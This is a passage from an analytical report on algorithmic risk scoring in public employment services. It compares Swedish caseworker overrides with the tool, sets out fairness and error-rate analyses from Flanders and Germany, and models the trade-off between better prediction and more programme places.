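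The ministry accepts that a randomised trial would give a more reliable answer. It could draw lots among school leavers with high ratings whenever they outnumbered the places. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by the Algorithm*, describe an earlier ministry proposal to test a risk model by scoring children at birth for their risk of harm and then observing for two years whether those at high risk came to harm. The minister, Anne Tolley, called for a halt because she took this to mean suspending child protection to check the predictions, which officials had not intended. A draw for youth coaches would be much easier to defend, because a teenager who missed out could still stay at school or get help elsewhere.

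## Sweden: what happens when caseworkers overrule the score

Sweden's score only produces a recommendation, and a caseworker makes the decision, whereas New Zealand's rating determines whom a contractor may enrol. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) compares 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022 with what would have happened if the caseworkers had always followed the recommendation.

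### The Swedish tool

Arbetsförmedlingen, Sweden's public employment service, began using the tool in March 2020, after a political agreement to leave most job-search help to private contractors. Its caseworkers now mainly assess jobseekers and decide who gets a programme. The tool recommends one of three options. People with the best prospects look for work on their own using online services. The next group gets job-search assistance from a contractor, such as coaching and interview practice. People with the worst prospects get intensive support, which may mean vocational training, a language course or a fuller assessment at a local office.

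The model has 26 inputs. Some come from the registration form, including age, sex, country of birth, disability, education and the job the person wants. Others come from the agency's records of earlier unemployment and programmes. The rest describe the person's postcode, such as its median income, unemployment and share of residents with non-European citizenship. The developers could use only one database, which had no record of past earnings. The score therefore relied heavily on postcodes and was poor at distinguishing between people in the same postcode.

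The outcome data had faults too. Staff checked case files by hand and found that 20 to 25 per cent mentioned a job or full-time course missing from the register. A model trained on that register therefore learns from data in which many people who found work or started a course are recorded as if they hadn't.

The model scores people by adding their estimated chance of full-time work within six months to their estimated chance of part-time work. For most of 2022, the tool recommended intensive support to people scoring below 0.2 and independent search to nearly everyone else, until they had been unemployed for 250 days. From 8 September, the cut-off began to rise after 180 days of unemployment, so the same score could lead to independent search in the third month and to a contractor in the ninth. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score.

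The agency calculated that the tool classified 68 per cent of people correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. Detailed Swedish records can improve on forecasts made from a few personal characteristics. In *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment*, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2023) linked unemployment records to national registers and predicted which people who lost their jobs in 2006 would leave unemployment within six months. With only age, sex, education, family and citizenship, their model reached an R-squared of 0.057 on the hold-out sample. Adding industry, municipality and records of income, jobs, benefits and migration raised it to 0.136, with an AUC of 0.72.

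The R-squared of 0.136 is not directly comparable with the 76 per cent in Australia, because a yes-or-no outcome among newly unemployed people is much harder to predict than time on income support in a group where many never leave it. Even a model that gave each person's exact probability would reach an R-squared of only 0.33 if those probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Most of the gain came from employment and benefit history, and a single year of that history was enough to get nearly all of it. Wealth data and IQ scores from military enlistment added almost nothing. An ordinary linear model did about as well as machine learning, so in Sweden, as in Australia, the choice of records mattered more than the algorithm. The agency's tool already used some employment history, such as days registered as unemployed, so it would probably gain less from the national registers than a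 model built on personal characteristics alone would.

### Weighing need against programme effect

A better forecast would still leave open whether the people at highest risk should get the places. Rambjer expresses the choice as a formula that gives each jobseeker a priority of

α(1 − y0) + (1 − α)γ

Here y0 is the chance of work without help, so 1 − y0 is the risk, and γ (gamma) is the programme effect. The weight on need, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1. The agency fills its places from the top of a list that ranks people only by risk at α = 1, and only by how much the programme helps them at α = 0. Rambjer assumes that the Swedish government cares about both.

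For the three groups in the opening example, the formula gives these priorities, in percentage points.

| Weight on need (α) | Group A | Group B | Group C | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | B |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 | B |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 14.8 | C |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 30.0 | 46.0 | C |

Group C overtakes B once α exceeds about 0.08. The threshold is low because the groups differ by 35 points in risk but by only 3 points in programme effect. A government at that threshold would give up one extra job per 100 places to help people whose risk is about 12 points higher. Many governments would probably accept that, and for them a risk score ranks these groups correctly.

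Rambjer argues for a stricter condition: for a government with both aims, ranking by risk is best at every cut-off only if the programme effect falls steadily as the chance of work without help rises. This condition is necessary if the ranking has to be right for every possible weight, but not if it only has to be right for one particular weight. In the table, B gains more from the programme than C, yet at α = 0.1 the formula ranks the groups C, B, A, the same order as ranking by risk.

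But individuals vary much more than three groups can capture, and two people with nearly the same risk may benefit very differently from a course. A caseworker who could spot that difference would improve on the tool even if its risk forecasts were perfect.

### How the study compares caseworkers with the tool

New jobseekers book a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker will take it, and the agency spreads the meetings among its caseworkers in no systematic way. Rambjer compared the clients of caseworkers who sent many people to programmes with the clients of those who sent few, and found no meaningful differences in age, education, origin or score.

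These caseworkers also have little influence on their clients beyond this one decision, because contractors do the coaching and a separate unit monitors job search. In Denmark, by contrast, a caseworker's optimism seemed to affect what happened to clients afterwards.

The study's measure of how well help is matched to need is the employment rate among people left to look for work on their own. If a caseworker gives the places to those who would struggle most, the people left over will be those who find jobs easily, so for a given number of places, a higher rate means a better match.

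Rambjer could observe this rate for caseworkers but had to estimate it for the tool, because nobody knows how the people in programmes would have done without them (the problem of selective labels). She began with everyone above a given score, whom the tool would leave to search independently. Caseworkers put some of these people in programmes anyway, and some caseworkers did so more than others. For each caseworker, she plotted the employment rate of the people left to search independently against their share of the group. She then extended the line to a share of 100 per cent to estimate how the whole group would have done with nobody in a programme. She repeated this for many scores to estimate how the tool would have performed with any number of programme places.

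The method needs no assumption about whether programmes work, but it depends on extending the line correctly. Caseworkers left between 71 and 97 per cent of their clients to search independently, so none reached the 100 per cent to which the line is extended. Rambjer also tried assuming the best and worst possible outcomes for people in programmes, but the resulting range was too wide to show a difference between caseworkers and the tool.

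### How often caseworkers overrode the tool, and with what result

Caseworkers overrode 13.5 per cent of recommendations, but the tool had much less influence on who got help than that figure suggests. They left 54 per cent of the people recommended for a programme to search independently, and sent 9 per cent of those recommended for independent search to a programme. The chance of getting a programme changed smoothly with the score, even at the cut-off where the recommendation switched, so the recommendation made no visible difference for people close to it.

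If caseworkers had always followed the tool, about 9 per cent of people would have gone to programmes, and 56.6 per cent of the rest would have found full-time work within six months. Caseworkers actually sent 12.6 per cent to programmes, and 56.5 per cent of the rest found full-time work. Because caseworkers gave out more places, the people they left out should have been more likely to find work than those the tool would have left out, but the two rates were almost equal. For the same number of places, the caseworkers' rate was 1.3 points below the tool's. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers matched help to need better than the tool did.

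The tool set a low standard for caseworkers, beating random selection by just 1.8 points. The average caseworker beat random selection by 0.5 points. (One sentence in the study puts caseworkers 0.5 points below random, but the study's table and other figures imply the opposite.) With places for about 13 per cent of people, a perfect forecast would have beaten random selection by roughly 8 points.

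The agency's own rules had also weakened the tool. Choosing people by the raw score would have beaten a random choice by 2.8 points. The cut-offs that rose with time moved places towards people who had been unemployed longer and away from newly unemployed people with poor prospects.

Overrides could still have been worthwhile if they gave places to people who benefited more. To test this, Rambjer compared the clients of caseworkers who often overrode the tool with those of caseworkers who seldom did. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate was associated with a full-time employment rate 1.4 percentage points lower at six months. At twelve months the estimate was 0.7 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because twelve months of data were available for fewer than half of the decisions. Cumulative earnings were about 3 per cent lower over both periods.

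People on a course have less time to apply for jobs, so some loss at six months is expected. But the loss shrank only slightly when Rambjer excluded people who were still in a programme. Most of it came from which people caseworkers chose, rather than how many. Twelve months may still be too short, since the Danish study of near-random caseworker assignment measured its gains from classroom training two years after the job loss. Rambjer's results are good evidence that overrides did not raise employment in the first six months, but weak evidence about later effects.

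Clients of caseworkers who outperformed the tool were about 5 percentage points more likely than other clients to have full-time work at six months. This comparison is partly circular, because Rambjer identified these caseworkers by their clients' employment. The caseworkers were not measurably more experienced than their colleagues, and they overrode the tool slightly less often.

The sample also leaves out many of the people that long-term risk scores are meant to find. It excludes people under 25, people already placed in special programmes after long-term unemployment, and anyone who registered at a local office, for instance because they needed an interpreter. Half the decisions were about people in their first two weeks of unemployment. The Danish caseworkers who forecast better than administrative records were judging a very different group.

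### The reasons caseworkers gave

Caseworkers had to record a reason only when they overrode a recommendation of job-search assistance. Rambjer classified the reasons they gave for choosing independent search instead. Her figures imply these employment rates, which she compares with 55.6 per cent for people chosen at random.

| Recorded reason | People | Found full-time work within six months |
|---|---|---|
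| Already has some work, or a job starting soon | 1,164 | 79% |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 62% |
| Already gets help from a job-transition organisation | 295 | 39% |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 38% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |

The agency's guidelines exclude people who have a job lined up, sit on a company board or get help elsewhere. These reasons account for nearly three-quarters of the cases in the table. In these cases, caseworkers were mostly applying a rule rather than rejecting the tool's forecast. The rule about company boards excluded people with poor prospects, so applying it meant that help matched need less closely.

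The 502 people whom caseworkers expected to find work did so more often than a random group would have. The comparison is rough, because people recommended for this service had usually been unemployed for at least six months, but it suggests that bad forecasting does not fully explain the caseworkers' results. Client preferences also affected them. Caseworkers could insist on a programme, and clients who still refused risked a sanction. Some caseworkers evidently preferred not to, and the people they excused had the worst prospects in the table.

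In the most common kind of override, caseworkers sent nearly 11,000 people to intensive support although the tool had recommended independent search. Their reasons were not recorded. Rambjer suggests that they may have been looking for the people who would benefit most, and chose badly. But caseworkers may also have learned of an illness or a language problem and referred the person to a local office for a fuller assessment, which the study counts as a programme.

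The number of overrides is an estimate, because the agency's data do not contain the final decision. Rambjer mostly inferred it from whether a person started a programme within three months. Someone recommended for intensive support who found a job in week six, before a place came up, would therefore count as an override.

### Immigrants and natives, women and men

Caseworkers sent more people to programmes than the tool recommended in every group except immigrants.

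| Group | Tool recommended a programme | Caseworkers assigned a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Caseworkers narrowed the gap between immigrants and natives from 9.5 points to 2.6, almost entirely by giving more programme places to natives. The tool recommended programmes slightly more often to women, but caseworkers assigned them more often to men.

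One group may need more help than another, so a gap in programme places is not necessarily a bias. Rambjer's bias measure therefore multiplies each group's share in programmes by its chance of work without one, relative to the average, and subtracts one result from the other. A difference of zero counts as fair, so a group with a 40 per cent chance of work should have 1.5 times the share in programmes of a group with a 60 per cent chance.

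By this measure, the tool favoured immigrants by roughly 7 points. That figure implies that immigrants' chance of work without a programme was about a sixth lower than natives'. This would justify giving them about 1.2 times the natives' share of places, but the tool recommended programmes to them 2.4 times as often. The caseworkers' allocation favoured immigrants by close to zero points.

But the measure compares averages, while the tool selects people from the bottom of the distribution, where a small difference in averages can produce a large difference in shares. Suppose natives' chances of work average 58 per cent and immigrants' 48 per cent, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 points, about the spread of Mueller and Spinnewijn's predictions. If programmes were recommended to everyone with a score below 31 per cent, a perfectly accurate score would pick 7 per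 cent of natives and 17 per cent of immigrants. These shares are very close to the Swedish tool's, and Rambjer's measure would show a bias of about 8 points even though the score made no mistakes.

So the 7 points do not show whether the tool underestimated immigrants. It may have, since it used country of birth and the citizenship of a person's neighbours as inputs. Comparing how often immigrants and natives with the same score found work would be a better test. The measure is easier to defend for women and men, whose chances presumably differ less, and the shift towards men is harder to justify by need.

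Rambjer describes the tool as biased in favour of immigrants, but a recommendation benefits someone only if the programme helps them. Otherwise, they lose time and risk a sanction for refusing. She finds that the average override rate was associated with about 1.6 points less full-time employment among natives. The estimate for immigrants is about 0.9 points less, but it is too imprecise to show a clear effect or a difference between the two groups.

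### A randomised test of the service and its fees

There is better evidence on whether one of the programmes, the contracted job-search service, helped. When the agency introduced it, it randomly assigned people with scores near the cut-offs to either the service or the agency's usual support. Arbetsförmedlingen's *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* (2026), a report on the service's cost-effectiveness, summarises the results, which came out in October 2024. For these people, the service did not raise earnings or lasting employment, in the short or the long run, and it cost considerably more than the usual support. The trial did not test intensive support, so it does not show whether the people with the lowest scores benefited from it.

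The agency also ran a randomized test of tying contractors' fees to risk scores, which Sansone and Zhu recommend as a way to counter cream-skimming. It sorted participants into three levels and paid contractors more for those with lower predicted chances of finding work. Near the boundaries between levels, it randomly assigned equally employable people to the higher or lower fee. Their employment results did not differ. The test covers only people near a boundary, and it did not measure how much attention each person got. It is still stronger evidence than anything from Australia, and it suggests that a higher fee for harder cases does not by itself get more of them into work.

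An earlier analysis by Arbetsförmedlingen found that, within the same level, older people did worse than younger ones, foreign-born women worse than foreign-born men, and people with a disability worse than those without. Contractors may have concentrated on the people in each level who were easier to help, as Australian contractors have reason to do. The levels may also have been too broad to reflect differences in people's prospects. The results alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

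### What the agency has changed since 2023

In April 2023 the agency replaced the model that Rambjer studied. The new model uses time already spent unemployed as an input, whereas the old one used it only to adjust the cut-offs. The agency trained the new model on everyone registered as unemployed, not just new registrants. It also adjusts for programmes people have taken part in, so that the score reflects their chances without help. The agency puts the model's accuracy at 74.9 per cent.

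Arbetsförmedlingen (2023) also checked, as far as its data allowed, whether the predicted chances matched actual outcomes within groups defined by characteristics protected by discrimination law. It reports a good match with a few small deviations. This is close to the test that Rambjer's bias measure cannot provide, but it applies to the new model, not the old one.

Caseworkers now see which factors most influenced each prediction, and they can override any recommendation. They used to need a committee's approval to move someone into job-search assistance against the tool's advice. If their overrides match help to need as poorly as they did in 2022, this freedom could cancel some of the gain in accuracy. But caseworkers who can see that the model lacks a crucial fact may override it for better reasons.

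The contracted service has also changed. To earn the full outcome payment, contractors must now keep a participant in work or education for six months instead of four. They must also offer longer individual meetings to people in the harder levels. In 2025 the agency terminated 94 contracts after reviewing results. The average cost per participant has fallen from 21,760 to 19,520 kronor. A new evaluation of the service's effects is due by January 2027.

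The agency's plans for 2024 to 2026 included models that recommend programmes by their expected effect, which means estimating γ as well as y0. How useful the estimates of γ would be depends on the programme. Arbetsförmedlingen's research review *Insatser som leder till jobb* (2026) reports that, in recent studies, work placements help different groups about equally. If γ is the same for everyone, ranking by risk is the right choice as long as need gets any weight. Training, by contrast, works especially well for people whose occupations are in decline, and it has proved important to check that applicants are motivated and able to finish the course. Motivation may be easier to judge in an interview than from a database.

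The agency is also moving back towards personal contact. On its page *For a Sweden at work*, it promises designated counsellors and more in-person meetings for people with significant needs. A new organisation for placement services took effect in March 2026. Staff held 114,000 in-person meetings between January and April, up from 94,000 a year earlier. A counsellor who sees the same person repeatedly should learn more about them than a caseworker can in one remote meeting.

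## Flanders and Germany: who is wrongly flagged, and what better prediction is worth

The Swedish bias measure could not show whether the score was wrong about immigrants more often than about natives. The Flemish study *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers* (Desiere and Struyven, 2020) counted the errors directly, by checking how many people who found work had been marked as high-risk by the model.

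### Wrong flags in Flanders

The model belongs to VDAB, the Flemish employment service, which was gradually replacing its old rules with the model's predictions. It estimates a new jobseeker's chance of working for at least 28 days within six months. Its inputs include earlier unemployment, work experience, studies, languages, age, the jobs a person wants, and activity on VDAB's website, such as updating a CV.

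*The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence* (Struyven, 2020) compares three ways of flagging 33.8 per cent of all 288,765 people who registered in 2016: a lottery, a rule that flags everyone with low skills, and the model, which flagged people with less than a 45 per cent chance of work. The false-positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who found work.

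| | Lottery | Low-skill rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 50.2% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| False-positive rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False-positive rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Foreign rate divided by Belgian rate | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

The best-known result is the last number in the table. Among people who found work, the model had wrongly flagged those of foreign origin 2.6 times as often as those of Belgian origin. But it made fewer such mistakes than the low-skill rule in both groups. The ratio rose because the Belgian rate fell by more. A jobseeker of foreign origin who was about to find work was slightly better off under the model than under the low-skill rule, and worse off than under a lottery. (The low-skill rule was only a benchmark. VDAB's own rules went by age.)

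Removing origin from the inputs would probably not close the gap, because the languages a person speaks reveal a good deal about their origin. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about the Flemish model. The paper also says the model leaves out all sensitive characteristics, which is not quite right because Struyven's list of inputs includes age, but this doesn't affect the point about languages.

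### Why the error rates differ

Struyven's figures also imply how the model treated people who did not find work. These are the rough numbers per 100 jobseekers in each group.

| | Belgian origin | Foreign origin |
|---|---|---|
| Found work | 55 | 37 |
| Found work, but flagged | 8 | 14 |
| Did not find work | 45 | 63 |
| Did not find work, and flagged | 19 | 43 |
| Did not find work, but not flagged | 26 | 20 |

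The false-positive rate was about 15 per cent for people of Belgian origin (8 of 55) and about 38 per cent for people of foreign origin (14 of 37). Among those who stayed out of work, the model missed people of Belgian origin more often (26 of 45, or about 58 per cent) than people of foreign origin (20 of 63, or about 32 per cent). A flag was about equally reliable in both groups. It was correct for 19 of the 27 people flagged in the Belgian group (about 70 per cent) and 43 of the 57 flagged in the foreign group (about 75 per cent).

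A gap in false-positive rates can arise even if the score is exactly right about everyone. Suppose a score has only two values, high and low. In both groups, 70 per cent of high scorers and 30 per cent of low scorers stay unemployed. Groups X and Y each have 100 members, with 20 high scorers in X and 60 in Y. The agency flags all the high scorers.

In group X, 62 people find work (56 low scorers and 6 high scorers), so the false-positive rate is 6 out of 62, or 10 per cent. In group Y, 46 people find work (28 low scorers and 18 high scorers), so the rate is 18 out of 46, or 39 per cent. The rate in Y is four times the rate in X, even though the agency has treated people with the same prospects in the same way.

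To bring Y's rate down to 10 per cent, the agency could flag only 15 of Y's 60 high scorers. About 31 of the 45 who lost their flag would stay unemployed. When groups differ in their average prospects and predictions are imperfect, an agency generally has to choose between equal error rates and a single cut-off for everyone.

This does not show that the Flemish model is unbiased. Someone would still need to check whether people of different origin with the same score found work equally often. The flags were similarly reliable across groups, which suggests that the model did not badly exaggerate the risk for people of foreign origin. But this is a rough test, because people of foreign origin may have scored further below the cut-off on average.

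An agency can also move the cut-off. The model was most accurate at a cut-off of 66 per cent. With a stricter cut-off, it flags few people, most of them of foreign origin, so accuracy falls and the ratio between the groups' error rates rises. With a looser one, the ratio falls. It would reach 1 if the agency flagged everybody, but that would not help decide who gets a place. Struyven concludes that the model could be more accurate than the low-skill rule without a larger ratio, or equally accurate with a smaller one. Desiere and Struyven designed a chart of the possible combinations of accuracy and ratio so that officials could choose among them openly.

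### Similar accuracy, different people in Germany

Kern and colleagues report that the German employment agency stopped sorting jobseekers into its six categories in 2016 and 2017, but caseworkers still estimate each person's chances of finding a job and how long it will take. Researchers have used the agency's records to simulate how a model would do this profiling instead.

Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, used a 2 per cent sample of German labour-market records, covering 643,690 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2016. About 15 per cent of the spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. They trained four kinds of model on data up to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells from 2016, flagging either the 10 or the 25 per cent with the highest predicted risk. The results of the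 best model, which used boosting, imply the following figures for every 1,000 spells.

| Share flagged | Flagged, and became long-term | Flagged, but ended within a year | Not flagged, but became long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 37 | 63 | 91 |
| Top 25% | 74 | 176 | 54 |

Most flags were therefore wrong at either cut-off. Choosing at random would have been much worse, since only about 13% of spells that year became long-term. Based on studies from other countries, Bach and colleagues expect such models to beat German caseworkers too. Van den Berg and colleagues made that comparison in Germany for a six-month outcome and found only a small lead that was not statistically significant.

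Apart from plain logistic regression, the choice of algorithm made little difference to accuracy. Boosting had an AUC of 0.77, and a random forest and a logistic regression penalised for large weights both came within about 0.01 of it. Plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.70. Bach and colleagues suspect that it did worse because many of the 157 predictors overlap or add little information. But models with similar accuracy flagged partly different people. Of everyone whom either boosting or the random forest put in the top 10 per cent, only 65 per cent were on both lists. As the lists are equally long, about 21 of every 100 people on one list were not on the other.

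The same facts produce the same score only once an agency has fixed its model. Here, a developer's choice between two nearly equivalent models would have decided the outcome for a fifth of the people flagged. Some of this disagreement barely affects accuracy, because people close to the cut-off have similar predicted risks. But for a jobseeker who misses out, the result is as arbitrary as which caseworker they are assigned, and harder to notice.

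The models also differed in whom they flagged. The people flagged by plain logistic regression were older than those flagged by the other models at the 10 per cent cut-off, but younger at 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, both kinds of regression flagged non-Germans more often than the tree-based models did, although none of these models used nationality as an input.

### Highest risk or middle risk

*When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to test how the models treat women and non-Germans. Besides the two cut-offs, it simulated a policy, based on a system planned in Austria, that helps the half of jobseekers in the middle of the risk ranking.

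Leaving out sex and nationality hardly changed accuracy. In 2016, boosting had an AUC of 0.771 with them and 0.770 without them. The models were about as accurate for women as for jobseekers overall but less accurate for non-Germans, and least accurate for non-German men.

Non-Germans were less likely than Germans to be in the top 10 or 25 per cent by predicted risk, but considerably more likely to be in the middle half. The two groups actually became long-term unemployed at fairly similar rates, so the models exaggerated the difference. Under both high-risk policies, the models missed more of the non-Germans who did become long-term unemployed, while under the middle-risk policy they missed fewer.

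A made-up example shows how one set of scores can do both. Suppose there are 100 Germans and 100 non-Germans, and the agency sorts all 200 into groups by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Germans | Non-Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 30 | 20 |
| Middle half | 40 | 60 |
| Lowest quarter | 30 | 20 |

With the same model, Germans are 1.5 times as likely as non-Germans to get a place if places go to the highest quarter, but non-Germans are 1.5 times as likely if places go to the middle half. Incomplete records may partly explain why non-Germans are concentrated in the middle, because records kept in Germany are unlikely to cover jobs held abroad, and a model with little information about someone tends to predict something near the average.

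The German pattern is nearly the reverse of the Flemish one, where the model flagged well over half of the people of foreign origin and about a quarter of the others. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The two groups had very different chances of finding work in Flanders, but similar rates of long-term unemployment in Germany. The Flemish study used origin and a six-month outcome, while the German one used nationality and a one-year outcome. A German unemployment spell also ends when someone stops registering, so a person who gives up or leaves the country can count as a short-term case. An agency therefore can't assume that another country's findings about bias will hold for its own model.

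Kern and colleagues also tested whether the models treated similar people alike. For each jobseeker, they found the five others with the most similar records and checked how often the flags agreed. In 2015, boosting reached 93 per cent agreement when flagging the top 10 per cent, 89 per cent for the top 25 and 76 per cent for the middle half. They conclude that targeting the middle makes treatment less consistent, but much of the drop comes from flagging more people. Random flags would agree 82 per cent of the time if the agency flagged a tenth of people and only 50 per cent if it flagged half. Compared with random flagging, the middle-risk policy still does somewhat worse than the other two, perhaps because a middle band has two cutoffs that can separate similar people.

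Kern and colleagues lean towards making predictions accurate for every group and deciding openly which groups get priority for places, rather than forcing the models to flag equal shares of each group. Under German law, for instance, employment support should reduce women's disadvantages, and an agency could pursue that aim when allocating places without distorting its estimates of risk.

### More places or better predictions

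At the 25 per cent cut-off, seven in every ten flags are wrong, which is a reason to improve the model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares doing that with keeping the same model and adding places.

In their setting, an agency wants to reach the worst-off share of a population, β (beta), and has places for a share α (alpha). It fills the places in order of predicted risk. The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off who get a place. Two changes can raise V: more places, or a model with a higher R-squared. The prediction-access ratio compares them:

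gain in V from more places ÷ gain in V from better prediction

A ratio of 2 means that adding places reaches twice as many extra people as improving the model by the same number of percentage points. The agency should then add places unless they cost more than twice as much as that improvement.

If outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve, V has a formula:

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

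Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a cut-off on the bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls beyond both the predicted and the actual cut-off. For 1,000 people, of whom 150 are at high risk, the formula gives these results.

| | Places | R-squared | High-risk people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 0.15 | 48 |
| Better prediction | 150 | 0.25 | 58 |
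| More places | 250 | 0.15 | 70 |

Adding 10 points of capacity reaches 22 more people, and adding 10 points of R-squared reaches 10 more. The ratio of the unrounded figures is about 2.3.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for small equal steps, the ratio is at least 1 over a wide range of realistic conditions. This holds, for example, when R-squared lies between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off are between 3 and 50 per cent of the population, and the agency has no more places than people in need. When places are very scarce, the ratio becomes very large. They find that better prediction matters most at two extremes. An agency with no useful model gains a lot from a crude one, and an agency with a nearly perfect model can gain from removing the last errors if it has exactly as many places as it needs.

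They then tested this on the German records, using a boosting model trained on spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how long spells from 2015 would last. The model's R-squared was 0.15. About 15 per cent of spells lasted more than a year. With places for 10 per cent of jobseekers, the agency would have reached 28 per cent of these long-term cases, and with places for 25 per cent it would have reached 56 per cent. To reach three-quarters of them, it would have needed places for about 40 per cent of jobseekers.

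For 1,000 new jobseekers, this means offering 400 places to reach about 112 of the 150 people at high risk. The other 288 places would go to people who would have left unemployment within a year. A lottery for 400 places would reach only 60 of the 150, so the model is useful, but it is far from a substitute for more places. Extra places also bring diminishing returns. Increasing them from 100 to 250 reaches 42 more high-risk people, and increasing them from 250 to 400 reaches about 28 more.

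The ratio compares a one-point gain in R-squared with a one-point gain in capacity, but the two may not be equally hard to achieve. A 10-point gain in R-squared would be large in this field. In Sweden, Mueller and Spinnewijn gained about 8 points by linking national registers to a few personal characteristics, though for a different outcome. The cost of capacity depends on what a place is. If it is a €50 interview, the 100 extra places in the table cost €5,000, or about €230 for each additional high-risk person reached. If it is a €3,000 course, they cost about €13,600 for each one, and the agency has to pay again for every new group of jobseekers. An improved model also costs money to maintain, but far less per jobseeker. The finding therefore supports short early interviews with many people more strongly than it supports more places on long courses.

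V also leaves out the programme's effect, so an extra place counts the same whether or not it helps the person who gets it. If expanding a service means larger caseloads, each place may also help people less.

### What kind of information to pay for

The same group later studied which information is worth collecting (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*). They calculated how many people an agency would reach under every combination of capacity and data, so that officials can add their own costs and find the best combination for their budget.

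The German analysis sorts the data into five groups: personal characteristics, the person's situation just before the spell, the last job, the employment history, and the history with the agency itself, such as earlier unemployment, benefits and programmes. The last group brought most of the gain, and the others added comparatively little. This agrees with the results from Australia and Sweden, where past benefits or unemployment also contributed most. If each group cost as much as 5 points of capacity, the best plan would be to buy the most useful data first, to avoid choosing people almost at random, and then to fund more places. That cost is only an assumption, however, and the agency already holds much of the history in the last group.

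A simple model may then be enough. In the 2025 study, a decision tree with at most four yes-or-no questions had an R-squared about 5 points below the boosting model's, and its value was between 1 and 8 per cent lower, depending on capacity. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker could explain it to a client. It looks like the rule-based categories that agencies already use, but data determine its questions. *From rules to forests* (Junquera and Kern, 2025) compares rule-based and statistical profiling, and Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues cite it among the studies that report higher accuracy for algorithms. A poor rule can lose accuracy. In Flanders, flagging everyone with low skills was right for 58 per cent of people, against 66 per cent for the model.

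The answer also depends on the agency's goal, as the 2026 study shows by simulating a cash-transfer programme in Ethiopia with data on 4,694 households. Surveying a household costs $13 and a transfer is $100, both adjusted for local prices. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, a small increase in the number of transfers helped far more than the same increase in surveys, but once costs were included, the programme did best by expanding both together. When the researchers gave more weight to the very poorest, much of the initial budget had to go to surveys, because it now mattered which poor households got the money.

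Welfare agencies face a similar choice. The German studies count both a 13-month spell and a ten-year spell as long-term unemployment. An agency that cares most about people who would otherwise spend a decade on benefits needs a model that can distinguish them from the rest of the high-risk group. Better prediction would therefore probably be worth more to that agency than these results suggest.

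### When a wrong flag does harm

The 2025 calculations by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm. The same claim is a natural reply to the Flemish findings, since people who are wrongly flagged have little to complain about if a flag only brings an offer of help.

The reply is good where people can refuse without consequences, as school leavers can when a New Zealand youth coach phones them. If a flag brings a welcome offer, the apparent unfairness in Flanders is even reversed, because jobseekers of foreign origin receive more offers than they need, and the people with a grievance are the 26 in every 45 of Belgian origin who stayed out of work without a flag. Counsellors often know things about a jobseeker that the score does not capture, so they could also correct many wrong flags in a first conversation. Kern and colleagues treat support as a benefit in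 their German study, so they compare how many long-term cases the models miss in each group. Desiere and Struyven compare wrong flags, the more relevant error when a flag is a burden. Struyven notes that the importance of discrimination depends on whether the agency uses the model to support jobseekers or to monitor them.

The reply fails when a flag brings an obligation. In the United States, claimants predicted to use up their benefits have to attend re-employment workshops, and in Sweden people who refuse a programme risk a sanction. A person who would have found work next month then loses time they could have spent on applications, and may lose money too. Kern and colleagues add that some programmes can lead to insecure jobs or worse mental health. A flag can also do harm without an obligation if it lowers a caseworker's expectations, since Danish clients did worse when their caseworker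 was less optimistic. The reply fails completely if the agency uses a high score as a reason to offer less help.

When places are limited, someone who does not need a place may happily accept one while a person at higher risk goes without. The measure V accounts for this because it counts the people the agency fails to reach. But it does not count any harm to people who are wrongly flagged, so it favours adding places over improving predictions.

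In the table for 1,000 people, the 100 extra places reach 22 more people at high risk and add 78 wrong flags. The better model reaches 10 more people with the same number of places, so it removes 10 wrong flags. Let h be the harm of a wrong flag as a fraction of the benefit of a right one. Leaving costs aside, the extra places are worth 22 − 78h and the better model is worth 10 + 10h. The two are equal when h is about 0.14, or roughly a seventh. Above that level, the agency should improve its model before it adds places. The harm from a phone call that people can ignore is probably below that level, but the harm from a compulsory course lasting several weeks could easily exceed it.

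## Poland and Austria: scores used to give the highest-risk group less

In most of the systems described so far, people with high risk scores got priority for help. Poland and Austria planned the reverse. From 2014, Polish job centres kept the people with the worst scores out of most programmes, and in 2015 Austria began developing a model that would have shifted money away from them. Contractors who cream-skim usually act against the government's wishes, but under these plans the government itself would have told staff to spend less on the hardest cases.

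### Poland's three profiles

Polish officials introduced profiling partly to counter cream-skimming. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, a study of the Polish tool, critics had said job centres gave better-skilled people easier access to programmes. Supporters argued that an algorithm would standardise assessments across the country and make spending "rational" and "efficient". Sansone and Zhu later made much the same case for Australia.

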